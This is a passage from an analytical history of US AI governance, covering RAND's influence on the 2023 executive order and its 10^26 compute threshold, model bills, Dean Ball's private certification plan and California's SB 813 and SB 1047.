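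Nobody has shown publicly who first proposed the 10^26 threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that various scholars and AI companies have supported compute thresholds in general. Alstott's testimony put the exact figure on the public record 41 days before Biden signed the order. But an order of that length takes months to prepare, and RAND was already advising the White House. Officials could have taken the number from the testimony, or Alstott could have been repeating one that they and their advisers had already chosen.

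The threshold also drew technical criticism. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) questioned whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of computation. She found no clear scientific support for using computation as a proxy for risk and called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the nonprofit research division of Cohere, an AI company with a commercial interest in the rules, but her objection doesn't depend on that interest. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, defended the measure in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* as one of the simplest ways to assess a model's capability and risk.

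Hooker's criticism would be a stronger argument against a licensing law than against this order, because a mistaken threshold does much more harm when it decides who may release a product than when it only triggers a report. Under a reporting rule, a mistake means that a company does some unnecessary paperwork or the government misses some information.

### Alstott's six recommendations and section 4

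Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, two months after his letters to the four agencies. He claimed that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The testimony and the order are both public, so the claim can easily be checked against section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security.

| Recommendation in the testimony | What section 4 did | Match |
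|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, must report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Required owners to report clusters above 10^20 operations a second; ordered draft rules on identifying and reporting foreign cloud customers; set no security standard for clusters | Partial |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must keep security procedures that prevent theft or leaks | Used the same threshold, but required developers only to report what protection they had | Partial |
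| Independent assessors must examine these models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Required developers to report their own test results; told agencies to write guidelines and build testing tools; gave nobody the power to hold a model back | Weak |
| Companies and agencies get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No such provision | None |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it must check who their customers are | Ordered a framework to encourage screening, including of customers; told agencies that fund biology research to make grantees buy from suppliers who follow it | Partial |
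| All synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, must be screened for danger | Covered by the same framework, with no length stated in the order | Partial |

Cruz was right that the order covered the subjects of five recommendations, but section 4 does not include the sixth, a safe harbour. If by "captures" he meant that the order did what Alstott asked, he was wrong about that too. Alstott compared his third recommendation to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the agency can refuse permission. That recommendation was central to the licensing idea, and the order reduced it to a duty to report test results.

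Even the computing cluster rule was looser than Alstott's. Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. Ten thousand of these chips could therefore perform about 10^19 operations a second, a tenth of the order's threshold.

The obvious explanation for the weaker version is that a president can use existing law to demand information, but would normally need a new statute to make companies ask permission before releasing software. Alstott had been taking his licensing plan to Congress for the same reason. The order contained roughly the parts of the programme that did not need legislation.

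Some details in section 4 also have no counterpart in the testimony, such as the lower threshold for biological models, the labelling of AI-generated images and the programme for finding flaws in government software. Outside section 4, the order dealt with immigration, workers, civil rights and privacy, none of which Alstott had raised.

### How much RAND wrote

The resemblance between the two texts alone doesn't prove that RAND wrote any of the order, but Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping with the order.

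RAND's spokesperson, Hiday, described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Hiday also said RAND's job is to share its "research, analysis and expertise with policymakers", as quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

These accounts differ less than they seem to, because a think tank can send several pages of proposed wording and officials can treat it as a recommendation and rewrite every line. Neither RAND nor the White House has published the drafts that would show how much of RAND's language survived. Executive orders don't list contributors, so without Bordelon's reporting the public probably wouldn't have known about RAND's role.

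The evidence of RAND's influence is still much stronger than the evidence for any Horizon fellow. Nobody has connected a fellow to a specific clause, whereas RAND does not dispute that it advised on the order's provisions. It is fair to conclude that RAND staff helped write the reporting rules, and that officials decided which of RAND's ideas to use and removed the most demanding ones.

Cruz described the order as a plan to control what Americans can see and say, and suggested that RAND had earlier helped the administration censor social media. Section 4 of the order deals with labelling AI-generated content, but its reporting rules concern weapons, hacking and the theft of models. Cruz also wrote that officials could now monitor every company even considering an AI model, but the reporting duties applied only to models larger than any that existed. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable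 arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, though its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

Senator Cruz's questions to RAND were more reasonable than the assumptions behind them. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had advised the government on the order before it was published. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports five requests in all, including one for a list of meetings.

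### RAND's rules and its staff's doubts

Bordelon obtained a recording of a meeting where RAND employees raised concerns about the organization's work on AI. He told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that some feared RAND was being used to promote effective altruist ideas after taking Open Philanthropy's money.

In RAND's defense, Hiday told Politico that "strict guidelines" prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes the safeguards as staff training, screening projects for conflicts of interest, mandatory disclosure and naming the funder of each published study. A later RAND study, *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, carries the standard notice that its findings don't necessarily reflect donors' preferences.

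These rules suit published research better than they suit what happened in 2023. The licensing plan was a private document, the White House drafts were unpublished, and Alstott's testimony, according to a footnote, "is not a research publication". Readers of a RAND study can learn who paid for it, but an aide who received the licensing plan in April had no such notice and may not have known that Open Philanthropy was giving RAND millions that month.

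RAND also says publicly that it does not "advocate for specific policies". Alstott sent a licensing plan to 40 congressional aides, which is hard to describe as anything but advocacy, unless he was acting purely for himself. He labelled the plan "not a RAND report", which suggests that defence, and his Senate testimony had a similar disclaimer. But the senators invited him as RAND's expert, and RAND's name was part of the reason to listen to him.

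The same page contains the more candid statement that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what RAND studies. Bordelon's criticism starts with that influence. He told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy usually attached few conditions beyond a subject area, and that this was enough to create an "echo chamber", because sceptics of catastrophic risk were reluctant to criticise such a large funder on the record. Anonymous complaints are difficult to check, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would work even if every RAND researcher followed the rules on independence.

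The money probably didn't create Alstott's views. He was already circulating the licensing plan in the month of the first gift, and he had worked on technology risks in the White House. But the money could pay for more people and more time to work on the subject.

Matheny's own position was more awkward because in September 2023, while the White House was preparing the order, he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic was one of the few companies likely to cross the 10^26 threshold. RAND said it had reviewed the role for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". That deals with personal profit but leaves open whether someone with a formal responsibility for one AI company should lead an institute that was helping to write rules for all of them.

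### From CSET to the White House

A think tank's ideas could reach the White House through its drafts or through staff who took jobs there, as Matheny and Ben Buchanan did. Matheny worked at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and recruited Buchanan, who had run CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. CSET told Politico that it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Like RAND, it hosted Horizon fellows.

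The Washington Examiner found that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary and benefits, so taxpayers paid for his work, not Open Philanthropy. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office, by contrast, is paid with outside money. The reimbursement weakens the charge that a donor had bought a White House adviser.

Open Philanthropy's influence came earlier, when it funded CSET, the institute where Buchanan built his expertise. Matheny knew Buchanan's work from running CSET. When the administration needed someone who understood AI and national security, CSET had a candidate ready. Many think tanks hope to supply officials this way, and there is nothing improper about it, but few donors have funded a new institute so heavily just before the government's demand for its specialists rose.

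By the time of the executive order, Matheny and Alstott were advising offices where they had recently worked. They knew how the White House drafts an order and what officials there could use. This gave them a large advantage over a civil rights group with equally good ideas but no former White House staff, and financial disclosure rules would not reduce it.

Influence gained through appointments can also disappear quickly. The Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule on chip exports, the policy Buchanan had most clearly influenced.

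### What remained after January 2025

In an April 2024 paper on AI and false information, which Cruz quoted disapprovingly, two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress did not act, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Some of its tasks returned just over sixteen months later, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), but the administration withdrew it in May over fears that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors.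 The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the new order resembles parts of the 2023 order, but that companies take part voluntarily and the focus has moved to cybersecurity.

The new order also calls for classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, rather than a compute threshold, to decide which models it covers. This addresses Hooker's main objection, though outsiders can't check a classified test the way they can check a compute figure.

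The 2026 order is closer to Alstott's testimony than Biden's order was in one respect, because government experts examine the model themselves before its wider release. They still have no power to block that release. RAND's ideas did not necessarily lead to this similarity, since by 2026 the models' hacking abilities gave any administration a reason to examine them early. The consultancy EY noted that the Commerce Department had already signed voluntary testing agreements with several developers that May.

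The threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted the order in state law. California's legislators used it first in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, and again in SB 53, which he signed a year later.

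## Institutes that publish ready-made bill text

RAND shared its drafts with officials privately, but other institutes publish theirs as model bills. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state appointees, has drafted model statutes since the 1890s, and its commercial code governs the sale of goods in nearly every state.

A model bill saves a legislator's aides from having to define a frontier model, choose an agency to supervise it and work out the penalties themselves. The legislature's lawyers can start from the institute's text. Publishing the bill also lets companies and critics object to specific wording before any politician has to defend it.

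Writing a bill is easier than getting it through a legislature, though. A bill also needs a member to sponsor it, a committee chair willing to take it up, and allies who will write letters and testify, and its sponsor must be able to answer or withstand opponents' objections. The Center for AI Policy published a bill for Congress in 2024 and seems never to have found a member to sponsor it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private oversight of AI, found a legislator to author its bill in California, as well as a friendly committee and allies, but the bill lost its central incentive as it moved through the legislature.

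### A federal bill without a sponsor

On 9 April 2024, the Center for AI Policy announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The center's *Model Legislation* (2024) lists the main elements as permits, monitoring of AI hardware, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The draft sorted AI systems into four tiers, from low to extremely high concern, with heavier duties for higher tiers.

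The emergency powers were easy to criticize. The critic Neil Chilson said they could last six months. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. That limit matters, but two months is still a long time for a company under an emergency order. Many members of Congress would hesitate to give such powers to a new office.

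On the day it was announced, the draft was "so far without any congressional sponsors", according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it later. In 2025, the Center for AI Policy released another complete draft, the Responsible AI Act, again as a resource for lawmakers, which suggests the center was still looking for a lawmaker to sponsor its proposals.

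Members probably stayed away from the draft for several reasons. It combined at least five major policies, and a member who liked one would have had to defend the others. Different committees normally handle liability law, government permits and computer hardware, so each could have delayed the bill. The senators most likely to want licensing, Blumenthal and Hawley, already had their own plan.

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (July 2024) acknowledged that the election and a short congressional calendar made major legislation harder to pass. It asked instead for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections. By that autumn, within six months of publishing its own bill, the group was mostly supporting bills written by others. It praised AI bills from the House science committee and urged Congress to explicitly authorise the Commerce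 Department's reporting rules.

The group had some evidence of wider interest in its approach. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) matches the draft to one part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI, which had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories. But taking part in those consultations did not mean agreeing to support a bill.

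The draft could have had some influence even without a sponsor. The group invited offices to use "part or all" of it and offered to help adapt it, so an aide could have borrowed a definition without telling anyone, though nobody has documented such a case. The group's later funding crisis made it harder for it to keep promoting the text.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball wanted to keep American courts from regulating AI one lawsuit at a time. Under tort law, people can sue those whose carelessness injures them, so the victim of a crime committed with AI might sue the company that developed the model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed letting developers volunteer for strict private oversight in exchange for protection from such suits.

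Ball was then a fellow at Fathom and also held posts at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, and the Foundation for American Innovation. He wrote that the views were his alone. A major inspiration for his system was a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Ball disclosed that the system would cover Clark's company, Anthropic.

Under the plan, a public commission would license several private bodies. Each would write its own safety and security standards, certify developers that met them and audit those developers annually. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour, harm from the developer's own use of a model, or claims under other laws, such as civil rights statutes.

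Competition among the private bodies was supposed to encourage better and cheaper ways of checking AI systems, but it could also tempt them to win customers by being lenient. Ball's answer was to let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But if most of the industry used the same certifier, the commission might be reluctant to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

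Ball compared AI to electricity and the telephone network. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company over the fraudster's calls, and Ball thought it would be just as unreasonable to hold developers responsible for everything people do with AI. He also considered lawsuits a wasteful way to compensate people, citing estimates that victims receive only about half the money awarded in tort cases, compared with about 85 per cent under the federal vaccine injury programme. He feared that one bad ruling by judges and juries without technical expertise could set American AI back by months while China caught up.

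An AI developer has much more control over misuse than a phone company does, which weakens the comparison. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can often monitor how customers use it. Ball himself said that only the developer could take primary responsibility for some tasks, including making models resist manipulation and monitoring for illicit requests. His better argument is that regular audits could make companies do this work before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards.

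### The first version of SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat and former congressman, carried the idea in the California legislature as SB 813, which Fathom sponsored. The version that went to its first major hearing was dated 26 March 2025, shortly before Ball's paper appeared. The paper therefore looks more like a public argument for an existing plan than the bill's origin.

Under that version, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations". Each would submit a plan for auditing AI systems and reducing specific dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful persuasion and models that escape their developers' control. The attorney general could approve or reject a plan but not change it.

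*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the 29 April hearing, was highly critical of the bill. Staff explained that certification of an AI system would give a defendant an affirmative defence against any claim that the system had caused personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Such a defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves carelessness. Staff concluded that the defence would also protect companies that used a certified system, and even end users.

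This went well beyond what Ball had proposed. Committee staff imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway. If the cars' software were certified, the family of a pedestrian they killed could not sue the company or the developer. A coalition of civil society groups described an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down an airliner. Ball's paper excludes self-driving cars and autonomous drones, so these examples, the critics' most striking, were objections to the bill's wording more than to his plan.

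Their basic objection to both was that a developer that is safe from lawsuits has less reason to look for new dangers once it has its certificate. Committee staff added that a company using the AI might avoid looking for dangers, since knowing about one could make the harm look intentional. They also expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for business.

A group of academics and civil society experts replied that AI was changing too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent specialists could keep standards current. This is a good argument for private standards, but it doesn't explain why the companies that follow them need immunity. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such suits, pointed out that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and argued that injured people should not lose their rights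 because of bad ones.

Fathom also had a clear conflict of interest, even as a nonprofit, because it was proposing the entry requirements for a market it hoped to join. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the expertise to become certifiers, and some opponents doubted that any other organisation in the country could qualify. This conflict was more direct than any that critics showed involving Horizon or its fellows.

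Business groups opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague and objected that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to rely on established standards organisations. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was friendlier but warned lawmakers against setting expectations too early about what rules should exist and who should judge compliance.

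### What survived the amendments

McNerney gave up the affirmative defence at that first hearing. Instead, a court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, unless the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. Plaintiffs in negligence cases usually have to produce such evidence anyway, so the change removed most of the benefit to developers. Ball had considered such a presumption and expected that it could lead some companies to stay out of the scheme. The amendments also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules covering certifiers' boards and donors. The committee then passed the bill by 10 votes to none.

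The bill reached the California Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the committee warned of potentially significant costs for the state's Justice Department, and it did not pass the bill until January 2026. By then McNerney had amended the bill to replace the attorney general with a new state commission and rename the certifiers "independent verification organisations", or IVOs. The legal presumption seems to have been removed too. The summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) does not include it, though an older cost estimate in the same document does.

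The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7. In June, McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan agreed to combine SB 813 with AB 1405, her bill to create a registry of AI auditors. Her support was valuable because she chaired the Assembly committee that would hear SB 813 on 1 July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists support from the Omidyar Network, several AI safety groups and the Little Hoover Commission, which reviews California's government. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, made its support conditional on letting the legislature appoint some members of the bill's commission, and McNerney agreed.

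The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not know enough to set standards for everything from medicine to transport. The final version dropped the commission and gave the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In August, BSA, a software industry group, still thought a California framework for IVOs was premature, partly because the state had no general requirement for private companies to audit their AI. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

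The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), differs from the original proposal on almost every important point:

| | Ball's paper | SB 813 in March 2025 | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the AI | Private bodies certify developers | Private organisations certify developers, models or applications; the wording was unclear | IVOs assess the risks of AI systems; the law gives them no power to certify |
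| Who oversees the checkers | A commission of officials and outside experts licenses them and can revoke the licence | The attorney general designates them for three years and can revoke the designation | The Government Operations Agency designates them and sets procedures for suspending or removing them |
| Who sets the standards | Each private body | Each private organisation, in its plan | The agency identifies standards with advice from working groups; IVOs propose their own methods |
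| Legal protection | No tort liability for misuse by others, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | A defence against all injury and property damage claims, except for intentional misconduct | No immunity or presumption; an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

The last clause is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had asked for in April 2025, and it gives the critics of immunity almost everything they wanted. A company can tell the court that it was audited under a recognised standard, but the court can still find that it was careless.

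The signed law also dropped some of the safety content. The first version required certifiers to have a plan for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The signed version refers only to "the risks posed by an AI system or model", so an IVO might concentrate on biased hiring software and never test a model on biology.

The main remaining weakness is that an IVO may take payment from the company it assesses. The payment must be at market rates and can't depend on the result, but the company can still hire a different IVO after a harsh report. The law does require IVOs to report changes in any funding sources that could affect their independence, a stricter rule than Congress applies to the nonprofits that pay its fellows.

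The law also leaves companies with little reason to volunteer. Ball's main incentive was legal protection, but under the signed version companies gain only whatever value an audit may have in court and with customers. In 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that the trust a certificate creates might be enough of an incentive. Nobody has tested that yet, because the agency has until 2028 to set its criteria for IVOs.

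Fathom deserves a good deal of credit for SB 813, since it sponsored the bill from the first hearing and the bill's central idea, state-approved private examiners, survived. Outside checks also had other support. Independent evaluation was one of the main recommendations of Governor Newsom's expert panel on AI in 2025, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. A governor is more likely to sign a bill that follows his advisers' recommendations.

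### The auditor registry and a possible federal echo

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit in California must register with the Government Operations Agency, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The rule applies to audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the audited company for the subject being audited.

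Neither law requires an AI company to get an audit. By July 2026, legislators had put audit requirements into several California AI bills, but none had become law. Business groups had complained that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no common rules. AB 1405 partly answers that complaint by settling who may do audits, which makes it harder to make the same argument against the next bill that requires them.

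That demand may come sooner than the legislature planned. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. Mondaq reported that his order also raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

The clearest federal parallel to Fathom's plan is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. It would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organisations, and require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this as a concept shared with SB 813, the California bill, which had used the same name for these organisations since at least January.

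The order of events makes borrowing plausible, but the committee did not say who supplied the federal wording. Obernolte served in the California Assembly before Congress, so he or his staff could have picked up the idea from the state bill without Fathom's help. The federal draft also makes audits compulsory, whereas Ball wanted them to be voluntary. The draft appears to match in concept and vocabulary, but there is no public evidence that Fathom wrote it.

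## Advocacy groups as sponsors of California's SB 1047

Two years before Fathom's bill became law, three other advocacy groups sponsored a much more demanding one, SB 1047. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The bill would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe and answer to the state's attorney general if they failed to. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco already known for his housing laws. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

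Sponsoring a bill like SB 1047 takes months. After working out the wording with the author's staff, a sponsor writes to each committee, finds witnesses and supporters, publishes polls and helps decide which amendments to accept. Most of the persuading has to happen before the floor votes. The Assembly's privacy committee discussed the bill for 55 minutes and its judiciary committee for 42, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The full Senate spent four minutes on it in May and two minutes on the final vote in August.

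### From San Francisco salons to a bill

In 2023, Wiener attended a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. The New York Times traced his idea for the bill to these evenings, as quoted in the blog Astral Codex Ten's history of the bill's politics. The blogger adds that a former girlfriend of his own had explained the dangers of AI to Wiener in the senator's office, and learned months later that Wiener had taken her seriously. The rest of the blog's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, so it gives only their side.

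That September, Wiener outlined his plans in SB 294, an intent bill, which describes what the legislature hopes to do without creating any duties. This gave companies and advocacy groups a few months to react before he proposed binding rules.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, included endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. It also quoted start-up founders, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre and a former assistant secretary of defence. Bengio called the bill a major step towards requirements he had already recommended to legislators. Wiener argued that California had to act because Congress was paralysed and President Biden's executive order, which was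 later revoked, might not last.

### What each sponsor brought

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave the sponsors a connection to leading AI scientists. In 2023, its parent charity had organised a one-sentence public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

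Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the dangers had "no basis in reality". In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the analysis for the bill's hearing on 2 April, California Senate Judiciary Committee staff answered that industry leaders had publicly said otherwise, and quoted the statement from a sponsor's earlier campaign as evidence.

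Encode Justice, the youth group later known as Encode, brought in young activists and helped find allies outside the technology world. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, presented the bill as protection for her generation. Late in the campaign, the group recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill who later proposed private certification for AI developers. He complained that some of these actors dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI.

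Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with economic power, had different priorities. In its letter to the Senate committee, it argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller companies needed. Its main proposal was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for university researchers, start-ups and community groups. It also argued for rules requiring cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and barring them from favouring some customers over others. Astral Codex Ten reports, with some uncertainty, that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine these proposals with the safety ones.

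Combining CalCompute with restrictions helped politically. Wiener could also present the bill as an investment in Californian AI, and even Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute while opposing the rest of the bill.

Most of the other provisions came from AI safety work. Wiener took the threshold of 10^26 operations from the executive order that RAND staff had helped write. The idea of testing for dangerous abilities under a written plan resembles the responsible scaling policies of 2023. The rule that operators of large computing clusters must identify their customers resembles one of Jeff Alstott's 2023 recommendations to the Senate. This evidence does not show who wrote any particular clause.

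### What the final bill required

A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) could also become responsible for the result. *Guide to SB 1047*, an explanation of the August text by thezvi, a supporter of the bill, points out that this applied only if the fine-tuning used at least $10 million of computing power. Apart from some whistleblower protections, the bill placed no duties on smaller developers.

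Before training a covered model, the developer would have to:

- protect it against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut down the training, the model and any copies under the developer's control;
- write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for and limit serious dangers, publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general access to the full version.

Before releasing the model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The developer could not release the model if it posed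 an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

SB 1047 would have banned reckless releases of AI models without requiring developers to get a license. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, but a court could later have found that they had judged it badly.

From 2026, developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were complying. They would also have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and submit regular statements of compliance. Companies could not punish or silence employees who told the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner about violations or an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

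Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model. The last main part was CalCompute, though under the final bill a group of experts would only plan it, and only if the legislature provided the money.

### Who changed the text

The bill went through ten major revisions, by the count of Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*. Three versions show the main changes:

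| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; the state could change the computing threshold from 2027 | Much the same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
| Exemption for safe models | Yes, if the developer certified that it could rule out dangerous abilities | None | None |
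| Independent audits | "As appropriate" | Required before release from 2028 | Required every year from 2026 |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The division, supervised by a new board | The board and the attorney general, without the division |
| CalCompute | The state technology department would create it | No major change | Experts would plan it if the state provided funding |

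The exemption drew the sharpest early criticism. The March text required developers to consider, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Senate staff replied that developers who could not make the determination could still train the model if they took the required precautions, and expected that most developers would be unable to make it.

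Wiener first adjusted the wording. The marked-up April text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), changed the determination to a "limited duty exemption". A later draft from the Legislature called for developers to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, a lower standard than ruling out the possibility of danger.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed the exemption altogether. Its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) quoted the Chamber's catch-22 argument with approval but drew a conclusion the Chamber can't have wanted. Committee staff reasoned that if nobody could sensibly claim the exemption before training, every developer of a covered model should have to follow the rules.

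The committee also strengthened other parts of the bill. The earlier text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which staff worried only required them to try, so the new text clearly prohibited release. Staff also closed a loophole that might have let a developer avoid the rules by copying its own model onto different hardware and calling the copy a "derivative".

Mandatory audits began as a request from the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill but did not sponsor it. In April, the institute told the Senate committee that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The Assembly committee added the audits in June, and the final text made them start two years earlier. The institute had also asked Wiener to remove the $500 million damage threshold, arguing that developers would struggle to predict the size of a loss during testing,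 but he kept it.

The sponsors took part in these negotiations. One clause excluded harms that would be just as easy to cause without the AI model. Assembly staff pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, since the maker could have used a knife instead. Wiener and the sponsors explained that they meant to exclude only information people could easily find elsewhere, and the committee narrowed the clause accordingly. Staff still thought the new version was imperfect, and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

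In July, Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it could not support the bill without changes. It wanted him to reduce "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules". Anthropic was the first major developer of generative AI to show publicly that it was willing to work with him on the bill, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*.

The August amendments partly met its objections. KQED reported that the attorney general could no longer sue a company over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The March text had already limited court-ordered shutdowns and model deletions to cases of actual harm or imminent threat, so the change probably mattered most for fines. These could have reached 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

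Wiener also dropped the Frontier Model Division, which would have issued safety guidance and reviewed companies' reports. He changed the main standard from reasonable assurance to "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases. He told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor, who faced a huge budget deficit, and denied that the changes made the bill weak.

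Losing the division weakened the bill, because without its guidance a court would have had to decide what counted as careful AI development, probably after something had already gone wrong. But the final version was tougher than the March one on audits and on releasing dangerous models. Anthropic eventually said, without much enthusiasm, that the bill was good on balance. Of the other leading developers, only Elon Musk's xAI was at least as supportive.

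### The coalition

As of April, 38 organisations besides the sponsors had registered their support with the Senate committee. Most were AI safety groups or small technology companies, but they also included a council of ironworkers' unions and the progressive group Indivisible.

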